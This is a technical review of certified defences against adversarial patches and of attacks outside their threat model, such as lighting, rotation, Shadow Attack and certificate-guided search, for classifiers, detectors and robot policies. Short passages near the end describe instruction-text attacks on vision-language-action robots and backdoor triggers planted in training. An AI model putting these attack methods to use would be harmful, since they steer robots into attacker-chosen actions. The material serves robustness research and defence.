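Splitting a 2% patch into two independent halves lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by about 17 points, even with the same number of changed pixels. To hide both patches, the defence must try every combination of two masks, and the certificate requires a correct prediction under every combination of four. With 36 positions per mask, each mask for a 1% patch is about 56 pixels wide, so four masks can hide a quarter of the image.

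The computation grows even faster than the hidden area. One patch requires 666 predictions per certificate, two require 66,711 (the number of ways to choose up to four masks from 36), and three require about 2.4 million. He et al. give higher counts for two and three patches, 198,000 and 25.5 million, because they count pairs of combinations, many of which hide the same squares.

The researchers thought two-patch certification would take too much computation to run across a dataset, so they tested only the first round of masking, with two masks at a time. Against the 3% DorPatch attack, accuracy rose from about 10% to about 16%. Two masks cannot cover the attack's roughly thirty pieces, and masking all of them would leave little of the photograph visible.

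Certificates against sparse attacks cover scattered pixels, but Levine and Feizi's median certificate covers 16 pixels per ImageNet image, far fewer than DorPatch's smallest budget of about 1,500.

Training a network on attacked images helps somewhat but does not prove that it is robust. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against small changes to the whole image kept 70.7% accuracy when DorPatch altered 1.5% of the image, compared with 10.8% for a network with ordinary training. When DorPatch altered 12% of the image, the accuracy of the network trained on attacked images was 13.0%.

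### Defences that don't need the patch size

A defender who doesn't know the patch's size in advance can use a defence whose settings don't depend on it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides one for object detectors, against patches that make the detector miss an object, such as a pedestrian.

ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out each side in turn and runs the detector on what remains, which gives 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masked images is free of the patch, whatever the patch's size or shape. The detector can then find any object still sufficiently visible in that image. The defence collects the boxes from all the images and merges duplicates.

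This works because one clean view is enough to report an object. A classifier has to choose a single label, so it also needs a way to tell which view is clean. ObjectSeeker doesn't need this because it accepts detections from any view. An attacker may therefore still be able to make it report objects that aren't there, and its certificate covers only missed objects.

The certificate still requires a stated limit on the patch. Xiang and colleagues explain that only the defence is independent of the patch's size and shape. To evaluate it, they fix a set of patches and check, for each position, whether some patch-free view still reveals the object.

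Certified recall is the share of labelled objects that the defence provably still detects. An object counted as detected even if the box covered only a small part of it. On VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, the detector was tuned to find 80% of objects without an attack. Against a square patch of 1%, certified recall was 58.9% for patches far from the object, 46.7% for nearby ones and 18.0% for patches that could overlap it.

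The defence's settings don't depend on the patch, so it can be certified for many patch sizes and shapes. Increasing the patch from 1% to 10% of the image barely changed the results for patches that didn't touch the object, but gradually lowered recall for patches that overlapped it. For overlapping 1% rectangles with proportions from 16:1 to 1:16, recall stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%.

A second patch is harder to handle because a line must have both patches on its blanked side. The defence therefore tries every pair of masks, blanking two parts of the image at once. On 200 images with two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall was 24.6% for nearby patches and 5.1% for overlapping ones.

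### Estimating the size from the image

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, try to estimate the patch size from the attacked image. They start with masks that cover at least a quarter of the image and run a version of double-masking. If some mask gives a label that no second mask changes, they conclude that the masks are large enough to hide the patch and repeat the test with smaller ones. When no mask passes, the patch size should lie between the last two mask sizes. An existing certified defence then uses this estimate as its patch size, P.

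The first of the method's two assumptions is that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image. This is close to a real limit for existing defences, since a square wider than half the image would change more than half the votes in a defence that uses vertical bands.

The second assumption is that any single pixel of the patch can fool the network. Yang and colleagues present this as the most dangerous patch, but its size is the easiest to estimate. A real patch may stop working when a mask hides most of it, so a mask smaller than the patch can pass the test and make the estimate too low. An attacker who knows about the search could choose such a patch.

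The search also depends on its first round, because later rounds treat its label as correct. In that round, the defence has to withstand a patch covering a quarter of the image, and at that size PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet is only 20.5%. The final certificate therefore holds if the estimate is right, but the method doesn't prove that it is. A fixed, generous P gives a weaker-looking result, but the attacker can't influence the limit.

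### How processing spreads a change

The altered area can also exceed the limit after the attacker has applied the patch. Cameras and software blur, resize and compress images, and many of these steps calculate each new pixel from several old ones, so pixels outside the patch change as well.

Blur is the simplest example of a change spreading beyond the patch's edge. If a filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 5 × 5 square around it, a change can travel two pixels in every direction, so a patch 38 pixels wide can affect an area 42 pixels wide.

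JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each block separately. Changing one pixel can alter all 64 pixels in its block after decompression. A 38-pixel patch that starts at the edge of a block touches five blocks along each axis, or 40 pixels. If it starts at the fourth pixel of a block or later, it touches six, or 48 pixels. In general, the changed region can be as wide as

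8 × ⌈(P + 7) / 8⌉

pixels. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution, so each colour block covers 16 × 16 pixels of the image. A 38-pixel patch can then affect a region 64 pixels wide, or slightly more if the software smooths the colours when it opens the file.

The defender therefore has to choose P for the processed image that the masks are applied to. The next table applies PatchCleanser's formulas to a 224-pixel image with 64 masks.

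| Processing of a 38-pixel patch | Largest width afterwards | Mask width needed | Share of the image under one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 61 | 7.4% |
| Blur over 5 × 5 pixels | 42 | 64 | 8.2% |
| Compression in 8-pixel blocks | 48 | 70 | 9.8% |
| Compression with half-resolution colour | 64 | 84 | 14.1% |

Blurring the image before 8-pixel compression can widen the patch to 56 pixels, but blurring it after compression can widen the patch only to 52. Shrinking the image after these steps reduces the spread. If a camera compresses a frame 1,080 pixels high and software then shrinks it to 224, the seven extra pixels on each side of the patch become about one and a half.

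Resizing can spread the change too. Xiang and colleagues enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels before classifying them, using bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from a 4 × 4 block of old ones. A patch 5 pixels wide would become 35 pixels wide if it simply grew with the image, but interpolation can spread its effect across 55. If the masks are applied after the enlargement, as the paper's description suggests, the 89.1% certified accuracy for a 2.4% patch applies to a square placed on the enlarged image, and not necessarily to a 5-pixel patch in the original. Defences that work directly on 32-pixel images certify against the patch in the original.

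A defender who controls the processing can avoid the problem by applying the masks first and then resizing or compressing each masked image. Once a mask covers the patch, the attacked and clean images are identical, and they stay identical through any fixed processing that follows. The proof then holds with the original P, because double-masking works for any classifier and the processing can count as part of it. However, each masked image must be processed separately. This remedy doesn't work for lens blur or compression inside the camera, which happen before the software receives the image.

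### When the whole frame changes

Automatic exposure can spread a local change to every pixel, because a camera that keeps average brightness constant will darken the whole frame when someone adds a white sticker. Suppose the average is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 38-pixel patch turns an area of that brightness white. The average rises to about 0.417, and the camera reduces every pixel's brightness by about 4% to compensate. A mid-grey pixel far from the sticker becomes about five brightness levels darker. Automatic white balance can shift colours across the frame in the same way. Video compression predicts blocks from their neighbours and from earlier frames, so it can also carry a change well beyond the blocks the sticker touches.

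These changes are small and probably harmless to most networks, but they take the image out of A(x). A defender can recover the bounded form by comparing the attacked image with a clean one taken at the same, darker exposure. The defender must then certify that clean image too, and the attacker can choose among many exposures by making the sticker lighter or darker. Locking the exposure and white balance is simpler where the lighting is steady, as it may be around an indoor robot.

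Measurements of how far printed patches spread in real cameras seem scarce. The IAP results above give some indirect reassurance, since PatchCleanser still classified 66% to 91% of the frames correctly after the filmed patch had passed through a phone's optics and processing. But IAP wasn't designed to exploit the spread, and accuracy doesn't measure how many pixels changed. The spread from digital processing is easy to measure by running the same image through the software with and without the patch and finding the smallest square that contains every difference. With a real camera, sensor noise changes pixels between any two photographs, so a comparison can only estimate the patch's effect, and P needs an added margin.

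## Which attacks change the whole image or its meaning?

An attacker who scatters stickers across a photograph still leaves most of it unchanged. Many other attacks change every pixel, and some don't change the image at all. Choosing a larger P doesn't restore the guarantee against these attacks.

An attack belongs to the bounded-support set A(x) if the attacker changes only the image and all the changed pixels fit inside one allowed region. The table lists which of these two conditions each kind of attack breaks.

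| What the attacker changes | Condition that fails | Borderline case that may fit |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by faint noise | One allowed region | Noise confined to one small square |
| Rotation, scale or viewpoint | One allowed region | One small object turned on the spot |
| Colour, blur or weather | One allowed region | A puff of steam in one corner |
| Light, shadow or a sticker on the lens | One allowed region, if the footprint is large | A narrow beam, or a speck on the lens |
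| The robot's instruction or another input | Only the image changes | None |

Noise across the whole image falls outside the definition however faint it is, because the definition limits where pixels change, not by how much. Small movements of the image also fall outside it. Rotating a 224-pixel image by one degree moves each pixel in proportion to its distance from the centre, by about two pixels at the middle of each edge. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture by a single pixel is hard for people to notice but usually counts as a large change under any of the standard distance measures.

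Rotations and brightness shifts can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) tested an undefended ImageNet classifier with 74.4% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 37.0% when an attacker could rotate each image by up to 30 degrees, and to 18.4% when the attacker could shift the brightness by up to 40% of the full range.

Robots have similar trouble with altered scenes. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) cites LIBERO-PRO, a test that makes small changes to the tasks and object positions in the LIBERO benchmark. Four leading policies completed at least 90% of the original tasks and almost none of the altered ones.

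### When the right answer changes too

Moving an object can satisfy both conditions and still make the certificate useless. In the texture examples, the camera is 0.8 m from a table. If someone slides an 8 cm wide mug 5 cm sideways, its old and new positions together span 13 cm, or about 32 pixels, so a 38-pixel square contains the whole change.

If an attacker moves the mug that a robot is reaching for, the robot should reach for a different place. A certificate ties the robot's action to a prediction made with the mug's old and new positions both hidden, so that prediction cannot depend on where the mug is now. The bounded-support threat model assumes that the correct output stays the same under attack, which is reasonable for a sticker on the table but not for a target that has moved.

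### A lamp over the workspace

Watanabe and colleagues' own attack, FLARE, uses only one spotlight, pointed at the centre of the robot's workspace. It searches for the most harmful colour, intensity, height and beam angle. The attacker has no access to the policy's internals and cannot adjust the lamp during a run. The table gives the success rates of SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, in 500 simulated runs per group of tasks.

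| LIBERO tasks | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight | Optimised spotlight, after training with random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 93.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 47.2% |

Random spotlights already made most runs fail, so the policy seems to cope badly with unusual light in general. Training on images with randomly altered colours is not a complete fix. On a real arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, a policy trained this way learned to ignore colour. It succeeded in at most 48.8% of trials under normal light, compared with 78.8% for the ordinary policy. A robot that grasped perfectly but chose its ball at random would succeed in about half.

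Watanabe and colleagues varied brightness and saturation, but not hue, during training. The resulting policy succeeded in 95.0% of the ball trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. Another lamp might lower these measured rates.

Changing the lighting of a whole room can do more harm than changing a surface. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) adjusts indoor lights to mislead navigation agents. Its attacks succeeded in 47% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and task, compared with 38% to 88% for an optimised texture. A second version of the attack switches the lights at chosen moments to steer the agent further off course.

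### Spots of light that fit

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) lists earlier lighting attacks that used projectors, laser beams, shadows and reflected light. Some of these alter only a small area of the image. As with textures, a patch certificate covers such an attack if every changed pixel fits inside an allowed square.

For P = 38 and the camera at 0.8 m, the lit spot can be at most about 15 cm wide. A lamp 1 m above the table must therefore have a beam narrower than about 9 degrees. For a wrist camera 15 cm away, the limit on the spot's width is just under 3 cm.

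Even a narrow beam can reflect off a shiny object, brighten the surroundings or trigger the camera's automatic exposure, which Watanabe and colleagues left switched on in their physical tests. Two small spots far apart fail for the same reason as two distant stickers. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) optimises several light sources together, so the changes are unlikely to stay within a single small area. It also notes that bright surroundings can drown out a projected pattern.

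A sticker on the lens is out of focus, so even a small dot can blur across much of the frame. If the blurred dot fits within the bounded region, it is easier to check than a texture because it stays in the same place in every image.

### Why no mask helps

If an attack changes every pixel, only a mask that covers the whole image removes the change, and the network then has nothing to classify. Voting fails too, because the attack may change every vote.

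The agreement checks may not give any warning either. If a lamp turns the scene red, every masked image is red too, and the predictions may agree on the wrong answer. In Lu and colleagues' robot defence, the arm could keep missing the object while every check passes. Their theorem would still hold, because the red scene would count as the clean one. They tested only patches and textures, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

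Masks also leave a VLA policy's written instruction and position readings unchanged. If an attacker changes "put the bowl on the plate" to "put the bowl on the stove", every masked prediction follows the new instruction, and the predictions may agree perfectly. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes similar text attacks, adapted from attacks on language models, that make a robot carry out actions the attacker chooses.

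It also lists backdoors, in which an attacker tampers with training so that a hidden trigger later changes the robot's behaviour. Patch certificates cover a backdoor if the defender certifies the network after the tampering and the trigger is a small sticker, because the sticker is then a member of A(x). They don't cover a trigger word in the instruction, which is outside A(x).

### The Shadow Attack

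Whole-image attacks can also produce strong certificates for wrong labels. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, demonstrated this for certificates based on L2 and L∞ distance. Their Shadow Attack gradually lightens and darkens large areas of a picture, much as a soft shadow would. For each wrong label, it looks for a change δ that maximises

S(δ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ).

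S(δ) is high when the classifier gives the wrong label with a strong certificate. C, TV and Dissim are penalties, weighted by the λ values, that keep the change hard to notice. C measures the average change in each colour channel, TV measures jumps between neighbouring pixels, and Dissim measures how differently the red, green and blue values change. None of them caps the L2 distance between the original and altered images.

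One target was randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius, the L2 distance within which the label cannot change. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore optimised the perturbation δ on 400 noisy copies at once. Among the validation images on which the classifier gave an answer, the attack succeeded on all of them when it could change each colour separately and on 98.5% when it was limited to greyscale changes. The table gives the average certified radii.

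| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had the stronger certificates at every noise level. On ImageNet, they had stronger certificates only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin, though Ghiasi and colleagues write as if the result held throughout. To save computing time, they tried only ten target labels per ImageNet image, so a search over more labels might have found stronger certificates.

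They also attacked CROWN-IBP, which trains networks to have narrow interval bounds. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, its larger networks correctly labelled and certified about 29% of natural CIFAR-10 images, but also mislabelled and certified about 33% of attacked ones. For a limit of 2/255, the paper's text reports certificates for roughly 15% of attacked images, while its table implies about half.

### Why no theorem is broken

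Let g be the smoothed classifier and z the image it receives. A certificate of radius r means that

g(w) = g(z) for every w with ‖w − z‖₂ < r.

The certificate covers only images within r of z, and the original image x may lie outside that neighbourhood. If g labels x correctly and z wrongly, x must lie outside it, because g gives every image within r of z the same wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues say that the certificates remain technically correct.

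A very small change can take an image outside the neighbourhood. Brightening a 224 × 224 colour image by one level out of 255 moves it an L2 distance of about 1.5, which is more than any average radius in the table.

A certificate can also be false, but only if the proof or the code contains a mistake. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found such a mistake in an earlier certifier, which certified any output whose scores were all equal. An attacker who knew the network could search for an input that made every score zero, and the certifier would certify that input against changes of any size.

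Patch certificates have the same limitation, which DorPatch used to obtain false certificates. *MRCert* notes that a wrong label can also be certified when the patch is within the size limit, if the classifier already mislabels the clean image.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether an input is clean. Their example is a classifier that always returns the same label, which would earn a certificate for every image. They argue that a user can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. This goes too far if the user has good reason to trust the limit on the attacker. As they acknowledge, the guarantee then rules out a change of label, although the label may have been wrong from the start.

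### Certificates that help the attacker

Certificates can make an attacker's search easier. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses the certified radius to choose its step sizes. While the label is still correct, steps smaller than the radius can't change it, so the attack jumps beyond the radius. Once the label is wrong, the attacker can move back towards the original image by up to the radius certified at the new image and still keep the wrong label.

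Their attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks did, and the median change was more than 10% smaller. They recommend keeping certificates confidential, but this helps only if attackers cannot calculate the certificates themselves, which anyone with the network's weights can do.

Their experiments cover norm-based certificates, but both steps have a counterpart for patches. In derandomized smoothing, an attacker who sees a vote of 26 to 6 can infer that a 6×6-pixel square cannot work and start the search with a larger one. And if a mislabelled image has a certificate for patches of side P, the attacker can restore the original pixels in any one square of that size and keep the wrong label. Repeating this could remove unnecessary parts of a large attack, provided that each new image is also certified.

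### Certificates for noise, brightness and rotation

Other proofs cover some of the changes that masking cannot. For faint noise, randomized smoothing gives the radius

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, p_B is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. In their 2025 overview, Cullen and colleagues still describe randomized smoothing as usable with almost any network, whereas methods that calculate exact bounds become too expensive for large ones.

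A radius of that size is too small to cover a brightness shift of 40%, which can move an ImageNet image by about 155. Li and colleagues' transformation-specific smoothing varies the brightness at random instead of adding noise to individual pixels. Two brightness shifts in a row add up to a single shift, so an attacker's shift only moves the centre of the random ones. The same formula then applies to a single number, the size of the shift. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the vote shares are 95% and 5%, no shift of up to 0.49 can change the label. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 70.0% of images against shifts of up to 40%.

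Rotation is harder because software blends neighbouring pixels, so rotating an image twice doesn't give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. Li and colleagues instead rotate the image by many sampled angles and calculate a certified L2 radius at each. They then bound the distance between the image at any angle in between and the nearest sampled image. If that bound is smaller than every radius, the label is the same at all angles.

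This defense certified 30.4% of 500 ImageNet test images for rotations within 30 degrees and 26.4% for changes of scale within 30%. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The defense considerably reduced accuracy under the scaling attacks tested, from 49.8% for the undefended classifier to 36.4%.

The proof also covers only digital rotation within the image plane, with everything outside the largest centred circle blacked out. A camera that moves around an object captures new sides of it, which rotating the original photograph cannot reveal.

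Later certified results for rotation at ImageNet scale seem scarce. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces random noise with computer-generated views of a radar target from other angles. In experiments, its accuracy under attack was substantially higher than that of randomized smoothing with the same number of samples, but no proof guarantees this improvement.

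### Why separate certificates don't add up

Suppose an image has one certificate for rotations and another for brightness changes. If an attacker rotates the image and then brightens it, neither certificate covers the result. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much an attacker can gain by combining changes.

| Attack | Undefended accuracy | Certified accuracy with TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation within 30 degrees | 21.4% | 63.6% |
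| The same, with brightness shifts within 20% | 9.0% | 61.4% |
| The same, with L2 noise of up to 0.05 | 0.4% | 55.2% |

The noise in the last row would change each value by less than a quarter of a brightness level if the attacker spread it evenly, yet it removed almost all the remaining accuracy. The certified figures fell much less, but each row needed its own proof for the combined set.

A patch combined with faint noise is another such gap. In principle, a defender can close it by applying PatchCleanser to a smoothed classifier, since PatchCleanser's theorem holds for any classifier. If the smoothed classifier has the correct label and a certified radius of at least r on every two-mask version of an image, those predictions all stay correct when the attacker also adds noise of L2 size below r. Double-masking then returns the right label despite the patch and the noise. With 64 masks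 and 10,000 noisy copies per prediction, certifying one image would take about 21 million model calls.

### Which attackers are realistic?

Gilmer and colleagues would object that all these sets address the wrong problem. Their paper mainly criticises defences against small changes. They looked for a real system whose attacker has to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, but didn't find a convincing one. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and people who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture openly because their viewers don't mind.

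Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss it can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no machine learning and works on every classifier. Wind can also blow signs down, so a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier is worth having if it resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

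Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to start from what a particular attacker wants and can do. One of their categories is the "non-suspicious" input, which is anything a person would accept as genuine. This category describes many real attackers well, but nobody can define it as the mathematical set that a proof requires. Defenders must therefore rely on tests, which can overstate robustness. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than claimed.

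A narrow assumption is useful because a proof can rule out every successful attack within its limits, so an attacker has to try something outside them. Bounded support is also more realistic than faint noise, because people can put stickers on things. The same people could cover a sign with a bag or a larger picture of another sign, which would fall outside the assumption. But a passer-by can easily notice and remove a bag, while a small sticker may stay up for months.

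Assuming that an attack changes only a bounded region of the image becomes a problem when researchers test only attacks that fit the assumption. SmolVLA failed in most runs under lamps with random settings, so a few hours of testing with an ordinary spotlight would have exposed a weakness that no patch certificate addresses.
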